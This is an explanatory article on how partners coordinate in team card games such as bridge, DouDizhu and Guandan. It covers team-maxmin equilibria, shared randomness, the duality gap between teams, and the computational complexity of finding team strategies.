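# Partnership card games: how partners coordinate against an opposing team

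## Partnership card games and the ideas needed to analyse them

In partnership card games, players compete as teams. Partners win and lose together but cannot see each other's hands. During a deal they may communicate only through their bids and the cards they play, which their opponents also see. Contract bridge is the most studied example. DouDizhu and Guandan, two Chinese games, have many millions of players. These games combine coordination within a team and competition between teams, which researchers usually study separately.

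The two problems interfere with each other in the following bridge auction. South opens one spade, which shows at least five spades and a fairly good hand. West passes. North holds ♠QJ863 ♥5 ♦K9742 ♣83, a poor hand apart from its spades, and jumps to four spades, which commits the partnership to winning ten of the thirteen tricks with spades as trumps. In *Major Suit Openings*, a set of lesson notes on a Princeton University website, this jump shows a weak hand with five or more cards in partner's suit.

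South learns from the jump that their side has at least ten spades and that North has little else. East and West learn this too, because the rules entitle them to know what their opponents' bids mean. The jump also skips fourteen lower bids. Suppose East has a long heart suit. If North had passed, East could have bid two hearts, which commits East's side to winning eight tricks. After the jump, the lowest heart bid available is five hearts, which requires eleven.

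The lost bidding room also hurts North and South. If South has a very strong hand and wonders whether the partnership can take twelve tricks, there is little space left to ask. So the same lesson has North go slowly with a good hand, bidding a new suit at the two level and going to four spades a turn later. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019) lists three purposes for a bid: proposing a contract, exchanging information with partner and interfering with the opponents. North's jump did all three, and North could not have chosen one effect without the others.

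### The games

In bridge, four players sit as two fixed pairs, North–South against East–West, with thirteen cards each. The World Bridge Federation's *The Laws of Duplicate Bridge 2017* (2024) defines a bid as an undertaking to win a certain number of tricks beyond six, either with a named suit as trumps or with no trumps. There are 35 possible bids, in a fixed order from one club to seven no trump. Players take turns to bid higher, pass, double an opposing bid (which raises the stakes) or redouble. The auction ends when a bid is followed by three passes in a row, and the last bid becomes the contract. The player who first named the contract's suit, or no trump, for the side that won the auction becomes declarer, and the other side are the defenders. The defender on declarer's left leads a card, declarer's partner (the dummy) lays their hand face up, and declarer plays both hands. Once play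 starts, only the defenders have to coordinate, and each has to work out the other's hand from the bids and the cards played.

DouDizhu has three players and a 54-card pack that includes two jokers. *DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes the version that most online apps use. Each player receives seventeen cards, and an auction decides who becomes the landlord. The landlord takes the three remaining cards and plays alone against the other two players, the peasants, who form a team for that deal. The landlord leads a single card or a combination, such as a pair or a run of five or more consecutive cards. The others in turn must play a higher card or combination of the same type or pass. Four of a kind (a "bomb") also beats any ordinary combination, and the two jokers together beat everything. The landlord wins by running out of cards first, but if either peasant does so, both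 peasants win. A peasant with a hopeless hand can therefore still win, for example by leading a low single card that lets the other peasant get rid of one.

Guandan is played by two fixed pairs, with partners sitting opposite each other. It uses two full packs with jokers, so each player starts with 27 cards. As in DouDizhu, players aim to run out of cards, but the whole finishing order matters. *DanZero+* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) explains that only the team of the player who finishes first moves up in level, by one to three steps depending on where the partner finishes. A team wins the game by climbing past the level of the ace. Between rounds, the last finisher normally gives the first finisher a top card and gets back a card no higher than a ten. A round continues until both members of one team are out, so once one player has finished, their partner plays alone against both opponents.

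In Skat, a German game for three active players, the winner of the auction plays alone against the other two, who are partners for that deal only. In Spades, as *Bidding in Spades* (Cohensius, Meir and colleagues, 2019) describes it, partners again sit opposite each other, and each bids a number of tricks. The team's target is the sum of the two bids.

### Between poker and Hanabi

Heads-up poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Theory is most useful for games of this kind because some strategy guarantees a player at least a fixed average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A player can find that strategy without knowing who the opponent will be. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence for Card Games* (Niklaus, Alberti and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers had essentially solved the version with fixed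 bet sizes by 2015.

Hanabi, by contrast, has no opponent, so a code that reveals everything to a partner does no harm. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so that each sees every hand except their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to play the cards in the right order for one shared score. Many codes work equally well, but players who arrive with different ones fail together. Researchers call playing well with an unfamiliar partner, without practising together first, zero-shot coordination.

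Bridge, DouDizhu, Guandan, Spades and Skat are two-team zero-sum games, also called adversarial team games. Partners receive the same payoff, and one team's gain is the other's loss. A team can consist of one player, as the landlord does in DouDizhu. Niklaus and colleagues describe the interaction between partners as a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, set inside a contest between teams. This description is fair, but a team can't solve the two parts separately. Opponents can also understand a bid that is perfectly clear to the bidder's partner, and a bid meant to mislead them may fool the partner first. Bridge players therefore sometimes benefit from a vague bid, whereas a vague hint never helps the players in Hanabi, which has no opposing team.

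The standard poker methods assume that players remember what they have seen, so they do not fit bridge even if North and South are treated as one player to make it a two-player game. This combined player would have to bid for North without knowing South's cards, and then bid for South after forgetting North's. Rong and colleagues, and Zha and colleagues for DouDizhu, also cite the number of players as a reason why those methods do not carry over. Theorists have therefore defined separate equilibria for teams. Team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) is for partners who randomise independently, and team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor) is for partners who can plan shared random choices before the deal.

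### What players know and how well they play

An *information set* is the collection of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. A bridge player who has just picked up thirteen cards does not know how the other 39 lie, and there are about 8.45 × 10¹⁶ ways to divide them among the other three players. South's opening bid of one spade lets North cross off every deal in which South has fewer than five spades. East and West cross off deals too, but each starts from a different hand and so ends with a different set. In heads-up Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards, a player who has looked at them faces only 1,225 possible opposing hands. A peasant in DouDizhu who sees seventeen cards must allow for roughly 16 billion ways of splitting the other 37 between landlord and partner. (Zha and colleagues repeat an estimate of up to 10²³ situations in the average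 DouDizhu information set, which is more than the number of possible deals of the unseen cards.)

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choosing each shape a third of the time is an equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play protects a player from losing on average, but it does not ensure that the player will gain from an opponent's mistakes. For example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against the equal mixture. Niklaus and colleagues' claim that an equilibrium player beats anyone who is not playing an equilibrium strategy is therefore too strong.

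A further difficulty with teams is that playing a Nash equilibrium is only weak evidence that partners are playing well. Suppose two defenders want to show each other which suits they like. They could agree that a high card means "I like this suit", or that it means "I don't". Either agreement can be an equilibrium, since a defender who switches alone only confuses the other. But it can also be an equilibrium for one defender to pick between equally useful cards at random and the other to ignore the choice. Neither gains by changing alone, though both would gain by changing together.

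*Self-play* is training in which a program plays all the seats, or plays against copies of itself. A program that controls both defenders might start by playing at random. If high cards happen to come slightly more often from hands that would benefit if the suit were led again, the program scores better when it treats them as a sign of such a hand, and better still when it plays them that way more consistently. Over many deals, this becomes a signal. A second training run, with different early luck, may settle on the opposite meaning. Each version plays well with a copy of itself, but if the two versions are partnered, they misinterpret each other's signals.

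*Exploitability* measures how much a strategy loses, relative to the equilibrium value, against the opponent that best counters it. In rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one point, always showing rock has an exploitability of 1. Showing rock half the time and the other shapes a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because it loses an average of a quarter of a point to someone who always shows paper. Zha and colleagues judged that finding the best counter was intractable for DouDizhu. They ran tournaments instead, playing every deck twice with the sides exchanged so that neither program benefited from better cards. A tournament ranks a program only against the opponents that took part, so it cannot rule out a weakness that none of them exploited.

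A *convention* is an agreed meaning for a bid or a played card. (Bridge players often keep the word for artificial bids, whose meaning is unrelated to the suit named, but the wider sense is more useful across games.) North's weak jump to four spades depended on a convention. Another common one is to lead the fourth-highest card of a long suit. If a defender following it leads the six of hearts, eight hearts are higher than the six and the leader holds three of them, which leaves five among the other three hands. The leader's partner can see dummy's cards as well as their own. If those two hands hold four of the five hearts, declarer has exactly one. But declarer can do the same subtraction to learn how many hearts above the six the leader's partner has. Defenders who lead this way expect the information to help them more than it helps declarer, though on some deals it doesn't.

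### Scoring a bridge deal

Two ideas from bridge appear in nearly all the computer research on the game. One is *double-dummy analysis*, which works out the result of a deal when all four hands are visible and everyone plays perfectly. A declarer who lacks the queen of trumps normally has to guess which defender holds it, but in double-dummy analysis declarer can see the queen. The defenders can also see every hand, so they always find the best opening lead.

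Rong and colleagues used this analysis to score contracts while training a bidding program, instead of simulating the play of every deal, and they reported that it approximates expert results very well. That is good evidence for using it to score bids over many deals, but much weaker evidence for relying on it for any single deal. The analysis is useless for studying how defenders cooperate, because players who can see every card have no need to signal.

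The other is the *International Match Point*, or IMP. In a team match, two pairs from each team play the same deal at two tables, one pair sitting North–South at the first table and their team-mates East–West at the second. The scorer adds the team's two results and converts the difference into IMPs, using a scale in the federation's laws. Suppose that neither side is vulnerable in the auction from the beginning (vulnerability is set before the deal and raises bonuses and penalties). East doubles four spades and the contract fails by two tricks, so North and South lose 300 points. At the other table, the opposing North passes one spade, and North and South's team-mates, sitting East–West, reach four hearts and make it, for 420 points. The team gains 120 points overall, worth 3 IMPs, even though the jump to four spades lost points at its own table. Larger differences earn more IMPs, but less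 than proportionally. A difference of 1,200 points, ten times as large, brings 15 IMPs, and no deal can bring more than 24. One extreme result therefore counts for less in a long match than it would in raw points.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on coordination in these games addresses several different questions. Equilibrium theory concerns what a team could guarantee against the best possible opponents, and how much that depends on the planning its members can do before the deal. Exact computation calculates those guarantees, but only for games far smaller than bridge. Human partnerships show which agreements people find useful when their opponents are allowed to know about them, and cheating cases show how valuable a secret channel is to those who use one.

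Researchers can use self-play to learn whether useful agreements arise without human teaching, and how strong a program is when its partner is a copy of itself. Matches against champions compare programs with the best humans, over a limited number of deals and under the rules of that match. Researchers test separately whether a program's skill survives a change of partner, using cross-play, in which agents from different training runs, or of different kinds, play on the same side. Experiments with language models test whether a system trained on a great deal of text about these games can apply it when playing with a partner whose cards it cannot see.

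## Equilibrium theory: what a team can guarantee against its opponents

Two partners, Ann and Bob, play a small game against one opponent. Each of the three secretly places a penny heads up or tails up. If all three pennies match, the team scores 1 point, and otherwise it scores nothing. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, used this game to show how badly a Nash equilibrium can serve a team. These are the team's points:

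| | Opponent heads, Bob heads | Opponent heads, Bob tails | Opponent tails, Bob heads | Opponent tails, Bob tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ann heads** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann tails** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ann and Bob both show tails and the opponent shows heads, so the team scores 0. If only one partner switches to heads, the other's penny still fails to match and the score stays at 0. The opponent has no reason to switch either, because showing tails would give the team 1 point. Nobody gains by deviating alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But Ann and Bob would score 1 if they both switched to heads. Nash equilibrium is a weak test for partners because it only rules out gains from deviating alone, and partners can meet before the game and change both their plans at once.

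Switching to heads would not help for long, since an opponent who expected it would switch to tails. The team needs a strategy that does reasonably well whatever the opponent does, which here requires randomness. If Ann and Bob each toss their own penny, they both match the opponent a quarter of the time, whichever side the opponent shows. They both match half the time if they can copy a single toss that the opponent can't see. Much of the theory of team games concerns this difference between independent and shared randomness.

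### The coordinator who forgets

The usual way to allow for joint changes of plan is to treat a team as one player. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern modeled bridge this way in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), as a game between two players who each act through two representatives with limited ways to exchange information.

In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merge the members of each team into a single player, called a coordinator. The resulting *coordinator game* keeps the moves, payoffs and information sets of the original game. In bridge, one coordinator makes every decision for North and South, but decides for South knowing only what South knows. Any change that the partners could make together is now a change by one player, so in a Nash equilibrium of the coordinator game, neither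 team can gain by having its members change strategy together.

The coordinator must forget North's cards before bidding for South, which keeps standard poker methods from fitting bridge. A player with *perfect recall* remembers everything they have seen and done. Harold Kuhn analysed players without perfect recall in 1953 and gave bridge as an example, counting each side as one player.

Kuhn's main theorem compares two ways of randomising. With a *mixed strategy*, a player randomly draws a complete plan covering every situation before the game, then follows it. With a *behavioural strategy*, the player randomises afresh at each decision. Kuhn proved that the two are equivalent for a player with perfect recall, who can remember an earlier random choice and tie a later one to it. Without that memory, a player may do better by drawing the whole plan at the start.

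In the coordinator game, a behavioural strategy is an uncorrelated team strategy, in which each partner randomises independently. A mixed strategy is a correlated team strategy, in which the partners draw one joint plan and each plays their own part of it. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, a set of lecture notes, suggests imagining the joint plans in sealed envelopes. The partners meet in secret, write the plans, and pick an envelope at random just before play. They don't even have to meet on the day, because they could feed a common signal, such as the time on a clock, into a random number generator. (Their opponents can read the clock as well, so the partners would have to keep something else about the procedure secret.)

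The envelope repairs only part of the coordinator's memory. South knows which joint plan North is following but still doesn't know North's cards.

### Two definitions of a team's guarantee

The two kinds of team strategy lead to two equilibrium concepts. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be the sets of complete, deterministic plans available to the two partners, and let *u* be the team's average payoff over all deals and random choices. The letter ν stands for any strategy of the opposing side. A correlated team strategy μ is a probability distribution over pairs of plans, one from Π₁ and one from Π₂. An uncorrelated strategy consists of separate distributions μ₁ and μ₂, so the probability of each pair is the product of its two parts. Then:

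TMECor value = max over μ of [ min over ν of *u*(μ, ν) ]

TME value = max over μ₁ and μ₂ of [ min over ν of *u*(μ₁ × μ₂, ν) ]

In both cases the team chooses the probabilities that leave it best off after the opponents learn them and reply as damagingly as they can. The opponents know how likely each envelope is but not which one the partners have drawn. Carminati and colleagues define a TMECor as a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium of the coordinator game, so it also includes a best correlated strategy for the other team. They define a TME as a strategy for one team that achieves the second maximum.

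*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the TME. It studies one team against a single opponent in games where all players move once, at the same time. Its main results are that a team's best independent strategy is always part of a Nash equilibrium, and that no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff.

The second result has a short proof. At any Nash equilibrium, the opponent is doing as much damage as possible, so the team's payoff is exactly what its strategy guarantees. By definition, no independent strategy guarantees more than a TME.

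*On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) proves the first result for a wider class of games. Suppose that the team is playing its best independent strategy, but that no reply by the opponent can both hold the team to its guarantee and make every lone deviation unprofitable. Then there is a set of individual deviations that gain on average, whatever the opponent does. If every partner adopts their own deviation a small fraction ε of the time, the gain is proportional to ε, while the chance that two partners deviate at once is only of order ε², too small to cancel the gain. The team's guarantee would then rise, which is impossible because it was already the best available.

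This argument also shows a TME's limits, because the opponent's strategy deters each partner from deviating alone but doesn't deter them from deviating together. In the penny game, all three players toss fair coins at the TME and the team averages 1/4. If the opponent kept tossing a fair coin, Ann and Bob could average 1/2 by agreeing to show heads.

### Telling a partner without telling an opponent

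Private information is central to any card game, but the penny game has none. Carminati and colleagues add as little of it as possible. Chance picks a hidden bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability. Player 1 sees it and sends a bit that everyone can see. Player 2, who is Player 1's partner, and Player 3, the opponent, then guess the hidden bit without seeing each other's guess. The team gets +1 if Player 2 is right and Player 3 is wrong, and −1 otherwise.

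If Player 1 always tells the truth, Player 3 copies the public bit and the team always loses. Always lying is no better once Player 3 knows. Player 1 could instead send a meaningless bit and leave Player 2 to guess at random. Player 2 is then right and Player 3 wrong a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

It turns out that partners who randomise independently can't do better. Consider what happens after one particular public bit. Let *p* be the probability that the hidden bit is 1, given what Player 1 has sent, and let *a* be the probability that Player 2 guesses 1. Since the partners share no randomness, Player 2's guess has no further connection with the hidden bit. So:

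- if Player 3 guesses 0, the team wins when the hidden bit and Player 2's guess are both 1, which has probability *pa*;
- if Player 3 guesses 1, the team wins when both are 0, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

Player 3 picks whichever guess gives the team the smaller chance of winning. The product of the two chances is *p*(1 − *p*) × *a*(1 − *a*). Since *x*(1 − *x*) is at most 1/4 for any *x* between 0 and 1, this product is at most 1/16, so the smaller chance is at most 1/4. The same holds after the other public bit. The team therefore wins at most a quarter of the time, and its average payoff is at most 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2. Guessing at random achieves this payoff, so the TME value is −1/2.

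The partners reach that value only if the public bit carries no information. Suppose Player 1 tells the truth three-quarters of the time. After a public 1, *p* is 3/4, and Player 2 does best to guess 1 only a quarter of the time, mostly going against the evidence. Even so, the team's chance of winning falls to 3/16. Honest communication helps the opponent more than the partner, because the opponent can choose a guess after working out what Player 2 is likely to do.

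Now suppose the partners secretly toss a coin before the game. On heads, Player 1 sends the true bit and Player 2 repeats it. On tails, Player 1 sends the opposite bit and Player 2 reverses it. Player 2 is always right. Player 3 may know the whole scheme but doesn't know how the coin fell, so to Player 3 a public 1 is equally likely to mean 0 or 1. Player 3 is therefore right half the time, and the team wins half the time and averages 0. No strategy could guarantee more, since Player 3 can always guess at random and be right half the time, so the TMECor value is 0.

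The coin gives the partners a shared secret, like the key to a cipher. Partners without a coin may be able to find such a secret elsewhere. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) develops a model by Gossner and Tomala in which a team plays the same game many times against an opponent who sees the moves imperfectly. The partners' clearer view of past moves gives them a limited supply of shared secrets. In a card game, the hands can supply these secrets where the rules allow it.

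### What a coin can and cannot replace

Partners can sometimes guarantee more by talking privately during play than by sharing a secret coin. Celli and Gatti (2017), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extended the theory to games with several rounds of moves. They compared teams with no shared randomness, teams that coordinate only before play, and teams that can also talk privately during it. A team's value never falls from one of these to the next. In one example, the opponent secretly chooses heads or tails. One partner, the spy, sees the choice but has no move, and the other must match it to score 1 point. If the spy can talk, the team always succeeds. Otherwise it succeeds half the time, even with a shared coin, because the coin is unrelated to what the spy saw.

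| Game | Independent randomness | Secret coin before play | Private talk during play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three pennies | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Signalling game | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spy and guesser | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the signalling game, a shared secret coin helps partners as much as a private telephone line would, because they can already say everything they need to over a public channel. In the spy game, they have no channel, so the coin has no messages to disguise. Bridge lies in between. Partners can communicate publicly through the auction, but the channel is narrow and every bid also raises the contract. A shared secret would make their bids harder for opponents to read, but it would not give them room for more bids.

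### Why only teams with opponents need to randomise

A team with no opponents, as in Hanabi, never needs a coin. Let the team use any random strategy it likes, correlated or not. This amounts to choosing joint plan π with some probability μ(π), and the average payoff is

*u*(μ) = Σ μ(π) *u*(π).

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. So at least one of the joint plans does as well as the mixture, and the partners can agree to use that plan every time. The shuffle doesn't affect this argument, because each *u*(π) is already an average over all deals.

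A team's strategy guarantees only the result it gets against the opponents' most damaging reply. If Ann and Bob always show two heads, they are guaranteed nothing, because the opponent can show tails. Always showing two tails fails in the same way against heads. But if they secretly choose between the two plans with equal probability, they guarantee 1/2, since no single reply beats both. In general, a correlated mixture guarantees at least the average of what its parts guarantee, and it can guarantee much more because different plans can lose to different replies.

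This reason for randomising applies only when the opponents can adapt. If their strategy is fixed, the team's payoff is again an average over its plans, so some single plan is as good as any mixture. A bridge pair facing strangers in a short match therefore has little to gain from randomising, while a pair whose opponents have studied its habits may gain more. For the same reason, a program that always follows one plan can win a tournament and still be highly exploitable.

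### Who commits first

In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes no difference which player has to reveal their probabilities first. This is von Neumann's minimax theorem, and it is why such games have a single value. Farina shows that the theorem also holds for the TMECor, because payoffs are linear in the probabilities of joint plans and any mixture of two correlated strategies is another correlated strategy.

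It fails for independent partners. If Ann and Bob must reveal their probabilities of heads, *x* and *y*, the opponent can hold the team to the smaller of *xy* and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which is at most 1/4 by the same calculation as in the signalling game. If the opponent has to go first, the best choice is a fair toss, and the team answers with two heads for an average of 1/2. The team needs no shared coin when it goes second, because it can reply with a fixed joint plan. When it goes first, it would like to mix "both heads" and "both tails" equally, but independent partners can't do that, because if each shows heads half the time, they mismatch half the time.

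When both sides are teams, each would rather go second. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measured how much going second can matter. In one of their games, two teams of two play, and each player shows heads or tails. A team whose members match beats a team whose members don't. If both teams match internally, Team A wins when the teams show the same side and Team B wins when they don't. If neither team matches internally, they tie. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

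Suppose Team A has to reveal its probabilities first. Either "both heads" or "both tails" has a probability of at most 1/4. Team B shows that side and loses only if Team A shows it too, so Team B averages at least 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. By symmetry, Team A can average 1/2 if Team B reveals its probabilities first. Team B's result is therefore 1/2 or −1/2 depending on the order, a *duality gap* of 1. If each team had its own secret coin, the value would be 0 in either order.

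For payoffs between −1 and 1, the gap can be at most 2, and a gap of 2 would mean that the second team to commit always wins. Schulman and Vazirani proved that with *k* players on each team and two actions per player, the largest possible gap is exactly 2(1 − 2^(1−k)). That is 0 for single players, 1 for pairs and 1.5 for teams of three. They split the gap into two *defensive gaps*, one for each team, which measure what that team loses when it commits first without a shared coin. In their game of heads and tails, however large the teams are, a team averages −1/2 or worse if just two of its members commit before any opponent does.

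The same game marks a limit of von Stengel and Koller's theorem. If all four players toss fair coins, nobody gains by deviating alone, and both teams average 0. This is a Nash equilibrium that pays each team more than its TME value of −1/2, which can't happen against a single opponent. It happens here because two opponents at a Nash equilibrium need not be doing all the damage that they could do together. An average of 0 tells a team little about what it could rely on if its opponents started to coordinate. (Finding a Nash equilibrium between two teams is also as hard as finding one in games with no such structure, as *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves.)

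So "the value of bridge" is ambiguous unless we specify what the partners may share. If the partners on each team can randomize together in secret, the game has one value. Without that shared randomness, each team has a separate guarantee, and the two guarantees need not add up to zero.

### How much a missing coin can cost

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio between a team's correlated and independent values the *price of uncorrelation*. They rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 so that the ratio makes sense. They proved that the ratio is at most *m*^(n−2) in a game where *n* players, including the single opponent, each move once and have *m* actions. With two partners, going without a coin therefore reduces the team's value by at most a factor of *m*.

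The proof for two partners converts a correlated strategy into an independent one. Ann plays each action as often as she would under the correlated strategy, and Bob chooses uniformly among every action that strategy might give him. If the correlated strategy uses a certain pair of actions with probability *q*, Ann plays her part of the pair with probability at least *q*, and Bob plays his with probability at least 1/*m*. The pair therefore occurs with probability at least *q*/*m*. Since no payoff is negative, any extra pairs that occur cannot lower the team's expected payoff, so the team keeps at least 1/*m* of its correlated value.

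A matching game with *m* sides instead of two shows that the bound can't be improved. Partners match the opponent with probability 1/*m* if they share a random choice and 1/*m*² if they randomise separately. The loss grows with the number of partners who have to match, and sharing randomness among some of them recovers part of it. According to *Dicey Games* (2026), three partners in the two-sided game succeed with probability 1/8 if they all randomise separately, 1/4 if two of them share a source of randomness, and 1/2 if all three do.

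These bounds are exact but not very informative about real card games. If bridge is modeled as a game where everyone moves once, each "action" has to be a complete plan for every hand and every auction. There are so many of these plans that a guarantee of 1/*m* is close to no guarantee. Celli and Gatti restated the loss in terms of the number of ways a game can end. In their example with two partners and one opponent, the correlated value is the independent value multiplied by the cube root of that number. Their examples are also matching games, designed to make the loss as large as possible.

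Typical losses may be far smaller. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games of each of many sizes, with two to four partners against one opponent and, for two partners, up to 150 actions per player. They calculated the correlated value exactly and used the best independent strategy their software could find. With two partners and many actions, the ratio of the correlated value to the independent value settled at about 1.15, so the team lost about 13% of its correlated value by lacking a coin. The true loss is, if anything, smaller, because the software may have missed better independent strategies.

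The result is good evidence that matching pennies is unusual among games in general, but much weaker evidence about card games. In these experiments the players hold no private information and send no signals, and payoffs drawn at random seldom make one partner's best action depend closely on the other's. Basilico and colleagues also tried more structured games, and one family modelled on price competition seemed to show the opposite trend, with correlation mattering more as the number of actions grew. To find out how much a shared secret is worth in a card game, researchers have to solve the game, which is computationally hard even for very small card games.

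### Partners who want slightly different things

All of this assumes that partners want exactly the same result, which isn't always true in bridge. Partners share the score, but some people enjoy being declarer much more than being dummy, and will bid no trump on a doubtful hand to make sure that they get to play it.

Zhang (2026), in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, proposes a solution for such teams, first circulated in December 2025. The main example is a game of chicken between two partners. If both give way, each gets 6. If one dares and the other gives way, the daring player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, both get nothing. (There is also an opponent, but one of the opponent's two actions is always better, so the opponent plays no real part.)

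If only the team's total matters, both players should give way, for a total of 12. But each could get 7 instead of 6 by daring while the other gives way, so neither has a reason to comply. In a *co-opetition equilibrium*, a mediator draws a joint action for the team at random and privately tells each partner their own part. The opponent's strategy must be a best reply to the probabilities of the team's joint actions, and no partner may gain by disobeying, given what they can infer from the mediator's advice about the other partner's action.

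In the chicken game, under the best such arrangement, the mediator tells both partners to give way with probability 1/2, and tells each partner alone to dare with probability 1/4. A partner told to dare knows that the other will give way, so obeying is the best choice. A partner told to give way knows there is a 2/3 probability that the other was told the same. Obeying then yields 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3 on average, and daring yields 2/3 × 7, which is also 14/3, so the partner gains nothing by disobeying. The team's total averages 10.5, less than the 12 they would get if they could trust each other but more than the 9⅓ they get in the best Nash equilibrium without a mediator.

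In the signalling game, the partners needed the coin to keep a secret from an opponent. In this game, the mediator also keeps each partner's instruction secret from the other, because a partner who knew that the other had been told to give way would dare.

Zhang argues that ignoring such differences can be catastrophic, since the total falls to 0 if both partners simultaneously abandon the plan of giving way. If only one does, the total is 9, not far below 10.5. Zhang also proves that the loss can grow without limit, but the proof uses a series of games whose payoffs also grow without limit. The argument is more convincing about the instability of the original plan than about the size of the loss.

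The new concept is unnecessary when partners' interests differ only in size. Zhang shows that if each partner's gain from any change is a fixed positive multiple of the team's gain, the best co-opetition equilibrium gives the same result as treating the team as one player. Two partners who split their prize money 70–30 should therefore play as they would if they split it equally. The condition fails for the player who likes being declarer, since some bids help that player and hurt the team. Zhang's definition can't yet be used to work out how such a partnership should bid, because it covers only games in which everyone moves once.

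## Computing equilibria for teams, and what small solved games show

A computer can describe every strategy of a player with perfect recall with a set of equations about as large as the game tree, the diagram of all possible deals and moves. This description fails for two partners who can't see each other's cards, and finding their best strategy is much harder. It is hard even when they have no opponents.

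### The complexity results

Carminati and colleagues show this with a game slightly adapted from one by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern. It starts from a list of clauses such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Chance picks a clause and then one of its three variables. Player 1 sees only the variable and must call it true or false. Player 2 sees only the clause and must guess which variable Player 1 saw. The team wins if Player 2 guesses correctly and Player 1's answer makes the clause true.

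A complete plan for Player 1 assigns true or false to every variable. Any guess by Player 2 has a one in three chance of being correct, so the best guess is a variable that makes the clause true under Player 1's plan, if there is one. The team therefore wins a third of the time if some assignment makes every clause true, and less often if none does.

Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the classic *NP-complete* problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Estimating the team's winning chance to within a certain fixed margin is just as hard.

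The problem is hard because each partner's best choice depends on what the other would do in situations that only the other can recognise. If Player 1 could privately name the variable, the team could easily choose the better answer for each variable separately. Celli and Gatti proved that, against a single opponent, any team that can talk privately throughout the game acts as one player with perfect recall, and a computer can find its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

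When partners cannot talk privately, the difficulty depends on who the opponents are and whether the partners share a secret source of randomness. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a team's value is at least a given number.

| | Team against one player with perfect recall | Team against team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **TMECor (shared coin)** | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| **TME (no shared coin)** | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

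Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved the results for a single opponent in 1992. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm added the results for two teams in *Team Belief DAG* (2023). The class Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly with a device that instantly answers NP questions. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "do we have a strategy that works against everything they might do?", where even checking a proposed strategy may require such a device. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly larger than Δ₂ᴾ, and Δ₂ᴾ strictly larger than NP, but nobody has proved either.

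A computer can quickly check what a team strategy guarantees against a single opponent, because that opponent's best reply is easy to compute. Facing a second team makes the problem harder because that team's best joint reply is hard to find, as the clause game shows. The shared coin makes the problem easier because correlated strategies, unlike independent ones, can be mixed freely, so an algorithm can approach the best one by repeatedly computing best replies.

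These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular card game is hard. They also measure difficulty relative to the size of the game tree, and the tree for bridge is too large to write down. The results explain why fast methods for poker don't carry over to teams, but bridge couldn't be solved exactly even if those methods did carry over.

Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan considered bridge more directly in *A bridge between polynomial optimization and games with imperfect recall* (2020). When partners randomise independently, their average payoff is a polynomial in their probabilities. In the penny game, for example, it is *xy* if the opponent shows heads. Gimbert and colleagues showed that finding the best such strategy is equivalent to optimising a polynomial, which is hard in general. They also found restrictions on games and strategies, motivated by bridge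 bidding, that allow the problem to be solved in polynomial time, but this doesn't show that unrestricted bidding is easy to solve.

### Building a mixture one plan at a time

The best correlated strategy is the solution to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Unfortunately, this program has a separate variable for every joint plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the game tree. Celli and Gatti therefore add plans only as the team needs them, a technique called *column generation*:

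1. Start with a few joint plans and solve the game in which the team may mix only those.
2. Take the opponent's strategy from that solution and search all joint plans for the one that does best against it.
3. If this plan does better than the current mixture, add it and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In the penny game, suppose the list starts with "both heads". The opponent shows tails and the team scores 0. The best plan against tails is "both tails", so the procedure adds it to the list. The team then mixes the two plans equally, the opponent tosses a fair coin, and the team's average score is 1/2. No plan averages more than 1/2 against a fair coin, so the procedure stops. It has found the best strategy without trying the two plans in which the partners show different sides.

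The second step takes the most computation because finding the best joint plan against a fixed opponent is NP-hard. Celli and Gatti turned it into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, with one such variable for every way the game can end. Gabriele Farina and colleagues reduced the number of these variables in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (2018). They let one partner randomise freely while the others follow fixed plans, so only the fixed plans need 0-or-1 variables.

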